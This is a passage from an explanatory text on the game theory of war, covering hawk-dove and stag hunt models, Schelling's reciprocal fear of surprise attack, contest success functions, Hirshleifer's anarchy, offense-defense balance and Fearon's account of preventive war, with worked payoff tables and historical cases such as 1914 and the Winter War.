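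### When the victim can retreat

Biologists use a different model of a fight, the hawk-dove game, which *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019) traces to work by John Maynard Smith and George Price in 1973. Two animals want a resource worth V. A hawk escalates the conflict, and a dove retreats if the other animal escalates. Two doves share the resource and get V/2 each. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole resource without a fight.

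Two hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning. If the loser suffers an injury that costs it C, each can expect half of V minus half of C, or (V − C)/2. With V at 100:

| Injury cost C | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 140 | 100 | 50 | −20 | 0 | Chicken |

The contest is a prisoner's dilemma when the cost of an injury, C, is less than the value of the resource, V. Fighting a hawk is then better than retreating, so an animal does best to escalate whatever its opponent does. When C is greater than V, it does best to retreat from a hawk and escalate against a dove.

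Raising the cost of fighting far enough therefore ends the prisoner's dilemma in both models, but the resulting games differ. In the surprise-attack contest, every attack causes a fight, so a higher cost lowers T, P and S equally and leaves R unchanged. Once T falls below R, a player does better by staying peaceful than by attacking a peaceful rival. In the hawk-dove game, fights occur only between two hawks, so a higher cost lowers only P. Taking the resource from a dove remains just as tempting, but once P falls below S, a player does better by yielding to a hawk than by fighting it.

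To compare the boundaries, the costs have to be in the same units. Only the loser pays C, so a hawk-dove fight costs each animal C/2 on average. The prisoner's dilemma ends when that average reaches 50, compared with 30 in the surprise-attack contest. With the same prize of 100 and the same average costs, the payoffs T, R, P and S are:

| Average cost to each side | Victim fights | Victim retreats |
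|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60, 50, 30, 0: prisoner's dilemma | 100, 50, 30, 0: prisoner's dilemma |
| 40 | 40, 50, 10, −20: stag hunt | 100, 50, 10, 0: prisoner's dilemma |
| 70 | 10, 50, −20, −50: stag hunt | 100, 50, −20, 0: chicken |

In the middle row, where the cost is 40, the victim of a surprise attack expects to lose 20 by fighting, so it would rather surrender and get nothing. But if its rival knows that it can surrender, attacking becomes worth 100 instead of 40, which gives the rival a reason to attack in the first place.

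*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström 2019) finds a similar contrast in a model of two states with a disputed territory. Each state can send its army to occupy more land, and if one moves first, the other can concede or fight. If war is very costly, the game resembles chicken, because the other state will probably concede. Raising the cost of war can even make war more likely, because each state expects larger concessions and so is more willing to risk a challenge. But according to the paper, if states fear surprise attacks that lead automatically to war, high costs and a large first-mover advantage could instead produce the incentives of a stag hunt.

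During the Berlin crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American visitor that the city was not worth a war to either country, "but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier". Soviet forces already occupied the land around Berlin, so the West had to choose between conceding and starting a war. But if both sides advance at once, their forces may clash. Baliga and Sjöström cite China and India, whose soldiers began moving into the same remote border regions in 1958 and 1959. Neither government wanted a war, but neither could back down, and they fought one in 1962.

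The same behaviour can have opposite effects depending on which game the rivals are playing. Looking ready to fight can win a game of chicken, but in a stag hunt it may frighten the rival into attacking.

### Can fear alone start a fight?

A stag hunt should be the easiest of these games to settle, because neither side gains by attacking a peaceful rival. Fearon finds it farfetched that two states would fail to reach the better outcome if coordination were their only problem, since communication should easily solve it.

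Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could frighten each other into a fight that neither wanted. In a later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear. It seems that a small risk of attack could grow as each man repeatedly considers the other's fear.

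The $100 contest shows how much fear it takes. Let q be the probability that the other player will attack. When a fight costs $40:

- Holding back is worth 50(1 − q) − 20q, or 50 − 70q.
- Attacking is worth 40(1 − q) + 10q, or 40 − 30q.

Holding back is better only if q is less than 0.25. When a fight costs $70, the limit rises to about 0.57. So a player in a stag hunt can tolerate some risk of attack, and more when fighting is more expensive.

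Schelling asks whether a risk of attack that starts below the limit can grow until it exceeds it. In his example, each player has some chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, both players know these chances, and the limit is 50 per cent. If the chance is 20 per cent for each, both choose to hold back, and the risk of attack stays at 20 per cent. If it is 80 per cent for each, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and both choose to attack. If it is 80 per cent for only one player, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first player foresees this and chooses to attack too.

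Mutual fear never raises the risk by just a little. Either the known risks are enough to make at least one player attack, or both players can see that those risks are not enough and have nothing more to fear. Schelling adds that in the second case the players could talk, check that they understood each other and agree not to shoot, and neither would have a reason to cheat. Fearon agrees with him on this point.

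Fear does reinforce itself in Schelling's other models. If the householder's hand shakes more as he grows more afraid, the burglar sees this and becomes more nervous too, which makes both more likely to shoot. A military warning system can have the same effect even if its operators stay calm. They may mistake a seagull for a bomber, or the reverse. If they expect an attack, they will act on weaker evidence, which makes them more likely to retaliate after a false alarm. The other side then faces a greater risk of attack, so it has reason to act on weaker evidence too.

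Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, argues that a crisis can be stable even when striking first is an advantage. He identifies four general conditions that ensure complete stability in the games he studies. His subject is nuclear war, where even a successful first strike would not save the attacker from terrible retaliation. Fearon cites this work for the view that a spiral of fear cannot arise between rational adversaries.

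### The Hobbesian trap

The argument changes if neither side knows whether the other wants peace. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) names the resulting problem after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a few people who enjoy conquest could force everyone else to attack in self-defence.

Their reasoning can be applied to the $100 contest. Suppose a fight costs each player $28. A player who attacks also bears a private cost, such as guilt or trouble at home, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20. Attacking a peaceful player brings 80 − 28 = $52, minus the private cost. Only the one in ten players whose private cost is below $2 would attack a rival they knew to be peaceful.

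Everyone else would hold back if they were sure the other player would too, but each faces at least a 10 per cent chance of meeting a committed attacker. At that risk, attacking is better for anyone whose private cost is less than 2 + 0.1 × 28 = $4.80, which is 24 per cent of players. A 24 per cent risk makes attacking better for about 44 per cent of players. Repeating the calculation raises the share to 71 per cent, and then to everyone. So two players who would both have held back against a rival they trusted end up fighting, and each gets less than half of the $50 that peace would have brought.

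The spiral can also stop early. If private costs could be as high as $40, only 5 per cent of players would be committed attackers, and fear would raise the share who attack to about 17 per cent, but no further. Schelling could not produce this multiplier when both players knew the risks. In his example, each player has a single limit, and a small fear has no effect unless it crosses that limit. When players differ and cannot tell who they are facing, someone is always close to their limit, and each person who crosses it gives others more reason to be afraid.

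Even players who almost agree about their situation may be unable to keep the peace. In the model of Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, each side has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of what peace is worth, so neither can be certain what the other will do. The game continues until someone attacks, and R stands for the value of lasting peace. If both sides knew that value exactly, peace could last whenever R was at least as great as T. With private estimates, however accurate, two equal sides can sustain peace only if

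R − T > P − S

R − T is what a player loses by attacking a peaceful rival, and P − S is what it loses by holding back against an attacker. If each player values lasting peace at $50 in the $100 contest, R − T is c − 30 and P − S is 30, so R − T is larger only if a fight costs each player more than $60. Between $30 and $60, peace is possible if each player is sure the other will hold back, but small doubts can destroy it. The stag hunt at a cost of $40 is in this range. At $70, a player would hold back even if it thought there was a 50% chance that the other would attack, so peace survives.

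For the same reason, more destructive weapons do not always make peace safer. Suppose new weapons make surprise attacks bloodier, reducing T from 40 to 35 and S from −20 to −50, while R and P stay at 50 and 10. Attacking a peaceful rival becomes less tempting, but being caught unprepared becomes much worse. The risk of attack a player can tolerate falls from 25 to 20 per cent. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this may be why nuclear weapons seem to have deterred direct war between the superpowers, while semi-automatic weapons seem to have fuelled civil wars in Africa. The model fits that contrast, but other differences between the Cold War and those civil wars could also explain it.

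### Can talking prevent it?

Fearon expects communication to solve the problem, but whether it does depends on what the players already know. In his discussion of first-strike advantages, he assumes that states have no private information, so both know they are in a stag hunt. In the Hobbesian trap, a player doesn't know whether its rival is a frightened neighbour or a committed attacker. Either type would say it wanted peace, because either is better off if the other side holds back.

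Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can still help if committed attackers are rare. In their solution, the most peaceful players send a friendly message, and so do the most aggressive. Those in between send a tough one, because they mainly want to find out what the other will do so that they can do the same. The messages then lead to the following results:

- After two tough messages both hold back, because a committed attacker would have pretended to be friendly.
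- After one tough and one friendly message, both attack.
- After two friendly messages, peaceful players hold back and accept a small risk that the other is lying.

As committed attackers become rarer, the probability that both players send friendly messages and keep the peace approaches 1. This partly supports Fearon, but the solution requires players to interpret the messages in a rather intricate way. In their later survey, *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) add that talk cannot bring peace if every player who merely wants security loses little by attacking.

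A side can give better evidence of peaceful intentions by leaving itself unable to attack. In a model that the survey adapts from the political scientist Andrew Kydd, only a side that has mobilised its army can strike. If committed attackers are rare enough, the sides most averse to war will risk not mobilising. But those a little less averse will mobilise for protection, and if two of them see each other mobilise, they will fight.

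Something like this may have happened in 1914. Germany planned to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise. When Russia mobilised, it assured Germany that it was not preparing to attack, but Germany attacked France anyway. Baliga and Sjöström quote the strategist Fred Iklé, who believed that each power mobilised and attacked that summer mainly because it feared the enemy would otherwise strike a decisive blow first. They also cite the historian Fritz Fischer, who argued that Germany wanted territorial and commercial expansion. A believable Russian promise of peace might have stopped the German attack if Iklé was right, but would have made it easier if Fischer was right.

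## Does a more decisive way of fighting make compromise harder?

In the examples so far, a side's chance of winning was fixed or depended on who attacked first. It also depends on how much each side chooses to spend on fighting. In some conflicts a small lead in spending barely changes the odds, while in others it almost guarantees victory. Economists call a conflict more decisive when a small lead changes the odds more.

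### How spending changes the odds

A contest success function is a formula that turns the efforts of two sides into their chances of winning. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe the most common version. If A spends GA on fighting and B spends GB, A's chance of winning is

p = GA^m / (GA^m + GB^m)

The exponent m is the decisiveness. Suppose A spends twice as much as B:

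| Decisiveness m | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 5 | 97% |

The higher m is, the less the result depends on luck.

Suppose two equal sides contest a resource worth 100. Each chooses its spending without seeing the other's and pays whether it wins or loses, so A expects 100p − GA. Each side gains by spending more until one more unit adds only 1 to its expected winnings. If both sides spend the same amount G, one more unit raises a side's chance of winning by about m/(4G), which adds about 25m/G to its expected winnings. This equals 1 when G is 25m.

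| Decisiveness m | Each side spends | Each side can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 |

The odds are even in every row, so none of this spending gives either side an advantage. At m = 2, the two sides together spend as much as the resource is worth.

The formula fails when m is above 2. At m = 3, each side would spend 75 to win 50 on average, so it would do better to spend nothing. But if both spent nothing, either could take everything with a token force. No pair of fixed amounts is an equilibrium, so the sides have to make their spending unpredictable. In the extreme case, where the side that spends more always wins, each side's best plan is to pick an amount at random between 0 and 100. It spends 50 on average and has an expected gain of zero.

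### Arming is itself a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose m is 1 and each side can either spend 25 on arms or nothing. An armed side takes everything from an unarmed one:

| Arming | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A disarms | 50, 50 | 0, 75 |
| A arms | 75, 0 | 25, 25 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, but both would gain 25 if neither armed. The dilemma remains even if they avoid war by dividing the resource in proportion to their arms, because the payoffs are the same. A peaceful settlement can therefore save the cost of a battle but still leave both sides paying for the weapons that decide their shares.

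When the sides can spend any amount, the best amount for each depends on what its rival spends. With m at 1, the best reply to a rival that spends 4 is to spend 16, and the best reply to one that spends 16 is to spend 24. The game is therefore no longer strictly a prisoner's dilemma, but each side still ends up spending 25, and both would still prefer mutual disarmament.

Greater decisiveness increases the benefit of an arms agreement and also the temptation to break it. Suppose the sides agree to spend only 5 each, and one secretly spends 10:

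| Decisiveness m | No agreement | Both keep to 5 | Payoff to the cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 45 | 48.6 |
| 1 | 25 | 45 | 56.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 45 | 70 |

Cheating brings 3.6 more than keeping the agreement at m = 0.5 and 25 more at m = 2. But the sides also have the most to lose at m = 2 if the agreement collapses.

The standard formula is pessimistic about complete disarmament. It gives the whole resource to a side with one rifle if the other has none, however low m is. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a logistic formula, in which the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' spending instead of the ratio:

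p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(GB − GA)))

Here k measures how much each unit of difference in arms affects the chance of winning. An unarmed side can still win, perhaps because the attacker gets lost or runs out of food. If neither side has arms, the first unit raises a side's chance of winning by about k/4. If k is 0.02, that unit adds half a percentage point to the chance of winning a prize worth 100, so it is worth 0.5 but costs 1. Neither side would arm, so disarmament needs no enforcement. If k rises above 0.04, the first unit is worth more than it costs, and disarmament is no longer an equilibrium.

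### Winning everything or taking a share

Suppose two sides share a resource in proportion to their efforts, and then change the rule so that the winner takes everything. In a single contest, this change may not make them fight harder. With a resource of 100, a side that wins everything with probability p gets 100p on average, while a side that receives the share p gets 100p for certain. If both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain, they should put in the same effort under either rule.

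At m = 1 each side spends 25 under either rule. Both finish with 25 under the sharing rule, but under the winner-take-all rule one finishes with 75 and the other loses 25. Risk-averse sides would therefore prefer to share.

The two rules also lead to different behaviour when the contest is repeated. In *Dynamic Winner-Take-All Conflict*, Reuveny, Maxwell and Davis (2011) compare a model in which each round's winner takes everything with one in which the combatants divide the spoils. Behaviour is the same in a single round, but over many rounds the winner-take-all rule leads to shifts in dominance, to combatants putting all their resources into fighting, and to surrender. In an earlier version, Maxwell, Reuveny and Davis (2007) also report the rise and fall of great powers and the extinction of some combatants.

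Luck can build up when the winner takes everything. For example, two equal sides might contest 100 every year. If they share it equally, each has 150 after three years. If the winner takes everything and the odds stay even, there is a one in four chance that the same side wins all three years, leaving it with 300 and its rival with nothing, before subtracting what they spent on fighting. If the sides can use their winnings in the next fight, a lucky early win also improves the winner's later odds.

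A series of battles may still waste less than a single fight. The economists Konrad and Kovenock model a tug-of-war in which a side is more likely to win a battle if it is stronger or closer to final victory. A side that has fallen far behind has little reason to spend heavily on the next battle, and they find that this kind of repeated conflict can reduce the rivals' total spending. This may help explain why many animal species have hierarchies.

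### When a small lead grows

The economist Jack Hirshleifer connects decisiveness to the rivals' survival. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer 1995) defines "anarchy" as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Examples in a later reprint (Hirshleifer 2009) include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and miners who fought off claim jumpers in the California gold rush. Each participant divides its effort between using the resources it holds and fighting for more.

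Hirshleifer argues that this can be a stable order, but a fragile one. It lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it may break down into a formless state he calls "amorphy", or into a hierarchy.

To see why decisiveness matters, suppose two sides hold 55 and 45 per cent of a territory. Each year they spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, and then divide the territory according to the contest formula. The stronger side's share changes as follows:

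| Decisiveness m | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 53% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 55% | 60% | 69% | 83% | 96% |

When m is below 1, the larger side's extra spending wins it a less than proportional share, so its lead shrinks. When m is above 1, the stronger side can use each gain to win a larger one, and it soon takes almost everything. A compromise based on the balance of power is then hard to keep, because any small change in the balance will grow.

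The weaker side can resist by spending a larger fraction of its resources on arms, since it has less production to give up and more of its rival's to win. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a model in which each side divides its resources between arms and production, and the winner takes everything that both produce. Suppose one side has 120 units, the other has 80, and m is 1. Each spends 50 on arms, leaving 70 and 30 for production. They are equally likely to win the total of 100, so each expects 50, even though one started with 50% more than the other. Hirshleifer calls this the paradox of power.

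Greater decisiveness makes it harder for the poorer side to catch up in this way. The two sides put equal resources into arms only if the poorer one starts with more than m/(m + 2) of the richer side's resources. That threshold is a fifth at m = 0.5 and a third at m = 1. Below it, the poorer side cannot match the richer side's arms even if it stops producing.

Economists disagree about whether high decisiveness must end in breakdown. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, notes that Hirshleifer's model treats each group as a single person. In Hausken's version, each member of a group would rather let the others do the fighting. The system then remains stable even when decisiveness is well above 1, although it gradually becomes easier to upset. This is probably because members who avoid fighting leave their group with less effort to put into conquest.

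With three rivals, luck can also threaten stability. Polborn and Polborn (2025) study small groups that share power, such as a junta after a military coup, and find that the original division of power is rarely stable. For it to last, all three members must differ greatly in power, and the outcome of a fight must be neither too predictable nor too random.

A weaker side can also disappear without a war. In another model, Fearon lets two states bargain over territory that affects their chances in any later fight. If small changes in territory shift the military odds a lot, the weaker state gradually gives up all its territory. If they shift the odds only a little, the states settle on a stable division. Neither case leads to war as long as the odds change smoothly. But the states may fight if gaining a particular piece of territory, such as the far bank of a river, brings a sudden jump in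 military advantage.

In theory, m = 1 may be a threshold, but we can't yet say whether most real conflicts are more or less decisive than that. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these formulas in 2006. Skaperdas (2011) discusses the obstacles to making them, including poor data, sudden changes in how wars work, and the possibility that military spending is a response to the conflict whose outcome it is supposed to explain.

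### Could an all-or-nothing war make leaders more cautious?

A war can also be decisive in that it ends in total victory or total defeat instead of a small change in the border. Fearon argues that this can make compromise easier. The possibility of losing everything makes war less attractive to a risk-averse leader, which widens the bargaining range.

Suppose two evenly matched leaders each value a share of $100 by its square root, and ignore the costs of fighting. In a limited war, the winner ends up with $60 and the loser with $40. The average of the square roots of these amounts is about 7.04, so each leader values the war about as much as a sure $49.50. Each would accept any peace that gives them more than that, so the bargaining range runs only from $49.50 to $50.50.

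If instead the winner takes the whole $100, the range runs from $25 to $75, as in the earlier example of players who value money this way. Each side gets $50 on average in either war, so risk-neutral leaders would see no difference between them.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) applies this idea to European history. He studies offensive advantage, which he defines as how much better a state can expect to do by attacking than by defending. The usual view is that offensive advantages make war more likely. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argues that when conquest is easy, aggression takes fewer resources and succeeds more often, so it is more tempting.

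Fearon found that the record of European wars was mixed. In support of the usual view, neighbouring states have fought far more often than distant ones, and distance favours the defender. The major powers have also stayed at peace since the arrival of nuclear weapons, which favour defence if a state can protect them from a first strike.

Changes in armies and weapons suggest the opposite. Between 1648 and 1789, wars in Europe were frequent and costly, and tended to last for years without a decisive battle. From 1815 to 1914 they were rarer and less costly, and tended to be short and decisive. Fearon takes this as a sign that attackers had a greater advantage in the later period, when there was less war.

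His explanation is that before the French Revolution, a ruler could usually fight over distant territory with little fear of losing the throne. After Napoleon and the rise of mass armies, war was more likely to put the regime itself at risk, so even a greedy ruler might hesitate to fight.

This evidence is only suggestive because it compares two periods that differed in many ways. Fearon accepts that offensive advantages may cause war but matter less than other factors. He also suggests that European leaders after 1815 may have kept their forces small and defensive because they had seen what a mass army could do.

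Offensive advantage is also difficult to measure. Scholars often cite Germany's use of tanks in the 1930s as an example, but they often describe the tank armies of Cold War Europe as favouring defence. Fearon argues that Germany had learned to use tanks before its rivals did, which made it stronger but doesn't show that attacking had become easier than defending. He also objects that when Van Evera tested the usual view on European history, most of the explanation came from diplomacy, such as Britain's willingness to oppose an aggressor, and very little from military technology.

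Van Evera and Fearon may both be right, because offensive advantage can improve an attacker's odds and also raise the stakes. A leader who values money by its square root and has a 70 per cent chance of winning the whole $100 values war at 0.7 × 10 = 7, the same as a sure $49, which is slightly worse than an even split of $50. If attacking first raises the chance to 80 per cent, war is worth a sure $64 and the leader prefers to attack. Fear of total defeat can therefore keep a leader from attacking when the first-strike advantage is moderate, but not when it is large.

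### Can easier conquest leave states better off?

States may have to spend heavily on arms to keep the peace. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe) models two identical states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. If they go to war, the loser disappears, and the winner takes the loser's resources and no longer needs an army.

Bressler and colleagues find that a greater offensive advantage makes states worse off as long as they remain at peace, because each needs more arms to deter the other. Once the advantage is large enough, deterrence fails and they fight. Further increases can then make them better off.

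When attacks tend to succeed, wars end sooner, because fewer campaigns end in stalemate and the states fight fewer campaigns. Both sides also spend less on arms, because the result depends more on who is attacking than on who has the larger army.

A variant of the contest formula, in which one side has a better position, shows how this second effect works. With a prize of 100 and m at 1, two sides with equal positions spend 25 each. If one side's position would give it an 80 per cent chance of winning with equal arms, each side spends 16. At 90 per cent, each spends 9. Spending falls because extra arms are worth most when neither side has a better position.

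States do best when defence is very strong, because they can deter attacks with little spending. They do worst when neither defence nor offence is very strong, because peace then requires heavy spending and wars are long and destructive. When offence is very strong, they do better than in this middle case.

Suppose two states each produce 100 a year but must spend 40 of it on arms to deter each other, leaving each with 60. If one conquered the other, it would control both economies and no longer need arms. Suppose the war permanently reduced their combined output from 200 to 140. The winner would get all 140 and the loser nothing, so with even odds each could expect 70, which is more than the 60 it gets from an armed peace. If each had to spend only 10 on deterrence, peace would leave it with 90 and be better than war.

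This average doesn't show that one state no longer exists. An agreement could also do much better, because two states that united peacefully would have the full 200 between them. Bressler and colleagues also argue that federation is better than conquest, because it ends the arms race without a war. They consider conquest a possible improvement only if federation can't be achieved.

One of their examples is Japan's period of warring states, from about 1467 to 1600. At first, warlords could not easily conquer and hold large areas, and the country remained in civil war for more than a century. Three successive leaders then used new military organisation and technology to unify it, and a long peace followed. In China, the first emperor ended a similar period with a nine-year campaign, helped by advances in siege technology. Both cases fit the theory, but in both, unification succeeded and lasted,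 and it is harder to count the failed attempts that only added to the destruction.

Leaders have also often overestimated how easy an attack would be. Bressler and colleagues list several invasions that were supposed to end quickly but turned into years of attrition, including Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980. A leader who makes this mistake may give up a workable peace for a long, destructive war, the worst kind according to the theory.

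## Why attack now if a rival will be stronger later?

In a preventive war, a state attacks a rival because it expects the rival to be stronger later. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon does not go that far, but he thinks preventive motives have mattered more often than the fear of a surprise attack.

Fearon argues that a declining state attacks now because the rising state cannot commit itself to keep making concessions once it is strong. He finds the usual explanation, that the declining state would rather fight while its chances are good, incomplete. The rising state doesn't want a war while it is weak, so it should be willing to offer concessions, now and later, that make peace the better choice. A later war would also harm both sides, so it isn't obvious why the declining state should expect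 one.

### Bargaining over many periods

Fearon extends his model of war as a costly lottery by having A and B divide the prize in every period, without end, as two states might divide a river's water each year. In each period A claims a share, and B either accepts or fights. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize from then on.

The sides care less about later periods. The discount factor, δ, is the present value of receiving 1 in the next period. If δ is 0.9, receiving the whole prize of 1 in every period, starting now, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

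A's chance of winning a war is p1 in the first period and rises to p2 in the second, where it stays. Both sides know this. To see what B will do, start with the second period:

- War would then be worth (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cB to B. A takes as much as it can without provoking a war, which is a share of x2 = p2 + cB(1 − δ) in every period.
- In the first period, the most A can do for B is to let it have the whole prize. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + δ(1 − x2)/(1 − δ) to B.
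- War in the first period is worth (1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − cB to B.

B attacks at once if war is worth more than the best peace, which simplifies to

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²

Roughly, B attacks if it expects to lose a lot of power relative to its costs of war.

Suppose δ is 0.9, A's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and war does B damage worth 2 periods of the whole prize. From the second period on, A will take 0.7 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.9 of the prize, leaving B with 0.1.

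| Outcome | Value to B |
|---|---|
| War now | 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 |
| Best peace that A can offer | 1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 1.9 |
| Equal split for ever | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

An equal split would be better than war for both sides. Each would get 5, while war gives A 4 minus its own costs. But A would break the agreement in the second period, so B attacks.

If A's chance stayed at 0.4, A could never take more than 0.6 without provoking a war. Peace could then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 10) = 4.6 to B, so A could offer enough to prevent an attack.

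With these numbers, even a rise from 0.4 to 0.47 would make B attack. Patience makes the problem worse. If δ were only 0.5, the left side of the condition would be 0.35 − 0.4, which is negative. B would then not attack, however small the losses from war were, because it would care too much about having the whole prize in the first period.

The condition is valid only when A's later demand, x2, is less than the whole prize. Suppose war costs B 6 instead of 2. The formula for x2 now gives 1.3, but A can't take more than the whole prize. B gets 1 from the first period if it keeps the peace and 6 − 6 = 0 if it fights, so it gives in. The condition would wrongly predict an attack, because 0.23 is greater than 0.06.

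### Fear of a worse peace

B attacks now to avoid the concessions it would have to make once A is stronger. It does not fear a later attack, since in the second period A would take only what B would give up without fighting. Fearon gives the example of the war over Kuwait in 1991. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States. But it would have controlled so much of the oil the United States depended on that it could have demanded large concessions.

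Neither side in the model has private information or wants conquest for its own sake. The two sides agree about who is likely to win, so this kind of war doesn't fit Blainey's view that wars begin when nations disagree about their relative strength. Neither better intelligence nor an honest statement of A's intentions would prevent it.

B has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fighting in the second period unless it got half the prize, it would not need to attack in the first. But by then war would be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 to B, the same as a tenth of the prize for ever, and A knows that B would accept the tenth.

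A could avoid the war by limiting its own growth. In the example, B will not attack if A's chance of winning rises only to 0.46. Fearon uses this idea to explain compensation in European diplomacy. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains. They sometimes did, which gave the rivals less reason to start a preventive war.

The speed of the change also matters. Suppose A's chance of winning still rises from 0.4 to 0.7, but by 3 percentage points a period over ten periods. B never attacks, because A can now compensate B for each small loss of power as it happens. B receives 67 per cent of the prize in the first period, 40 per cent in the tenth and 10 per cent after that. B ends up as weak as it would after a sudden shift, but the larger shares it receives during the change make peace worth as much to it as war.

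### Germany and Russia in 1914

German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing military power. Fearon argues they had reason to, even if Russia would never have attacked them. A stronger Russia could have followed a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and the Near East, where its interests conflicted with those of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Austrian and German leaders worried that Russian support for the Slavs would destabilise the Austro-Hungarian Empire from within.

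Russia could have promised not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria's empire, but it would have been hard to check whether Russia was keeping its word. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a somewhat more aggressive policy, so Russia would have been tempted to pursue one. Fearon thinks such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

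Fearon concludes that fear of Russia's growth made Berlin much more willing to risk war, and that this combined with other causes such as private information. German leaders accepted a very serious risk that Russia would fight for Serbia, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands. That hope makes it unlikely that they had already decided on a preventive war. Fearon also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war on their own. A. J. P. Taylor's claim therefore seems too strong, at least for 1914.

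The model also leaves unclear why war broke out in 1914. Russia's power was growing gradually, and a gradual shift need not cause a war if the two sides can keep adjusting the terms of peace. One possible explanation is that Austria-Hungary could not safely make small concessions, because any of them might have encouraged unrest that threatened the whole empire.

### When the prize is a source of power

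So far A has grown stronger whatever the sides agreed, but sometimes the prize itself makes its owner stronger. Land can support an army or provide a good position for an attack, so a state that gives up land will be weaker in every later negotiation. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, suggests the same may be true of firms bargaining over market shares, if a larger share helps a firm survive a price war. Political parties face a similar problem when they negotiate an electoral system that will determine their future strength in the legislature.

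Bargaining over territory need not end in war if the odds of winning change smoothly with the amount each side holds. In Fearon's model, A's chance of winning in each period depends on how much territory it held in the period before, so if B fights as soon as A gains territory, A has not had time to use that gain.

Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the land, and they start with half each. δ is still 0.9 and B's costs of war are still 2. War is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to B. If A takes another 2 per cent of the land, B keeps 0.48 this period and begins the next with a war worth 0.48 × 10 − 2 = 2.8. Accepting the loss is therefore worth 0.48 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3, the same as fighting, and B lets A have the land.

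A can take another 2 per cent in the next period, and so on. When B has only a fifth of the land left, war is worth nothing to it, so it has no reason to resist losing the rest. Gradual concessions avoid a war, but B still loses all its land. Fearon compares this to Schelling's "salami tactics", in which one side takes what it wants a slice at a time. The slices are larger if war would harm B more, and smaller if B is more patient.

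Gradual concessions can fail if a small piece of land makes a big difference. Suppose A holds 40 per cent of a territory worth 10 and has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it in a war. Fighting would reduce A's payoff by 1 and B's by 2, so war is worth 5 to A and 2 to B. A would rather fight than keep its present share, which is worth 4. Both would prefer a permanent border that gave A 55 per cent, worth 5.5 to A and 4.5 to B, to war.

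But the land just across the present border includes a hill that would raise A's chance of winning to 80 per cent. War would then be worth nothing to B, so A could demand everything. Agreeing to the new border would guarantee B only one more period with 45 per cent of the territory, worth 0.45, so B fights.

Compensation could prevent this war. If A gave B an equally useful position elsewhere, A's chance of winning would stay at 60 per cent. Conceding the hill would then be worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.25 to B, slightly more than fighting. Fearon therefore considers the conditions for such a war restrictive. It requires that the sides cannot prevent a jump in the odds by dividing the land more finely or trading other land for it.

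His historical example is the Winter War of 1939 between Finland and the Soviet Union. The Finnish government refused to give up some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. One of its main reasons was that it feared Stalin, who had just imposed his programme on the Baltic states, would use the islands to press for more.

Fearon says only that this problem may have caused or contributed to the war. He notes that private information also hindered a settlement. Elsewhere in the article, he uses Finland as an example of a small state that might fight a losing war to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue, so the case fits more than one explanation.

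### Do these wars have a common cause?

Powell argues that preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and wars over strategic territory share the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. In a preventive war, the shift comes from something like faster economic growth. In a dispute over strategic territory, it comes from conceding territory. When there is a first-strike advantage, it comes from continuing to negotiate, because a side that gives up its chance to strike first leaves that chance to its rival.

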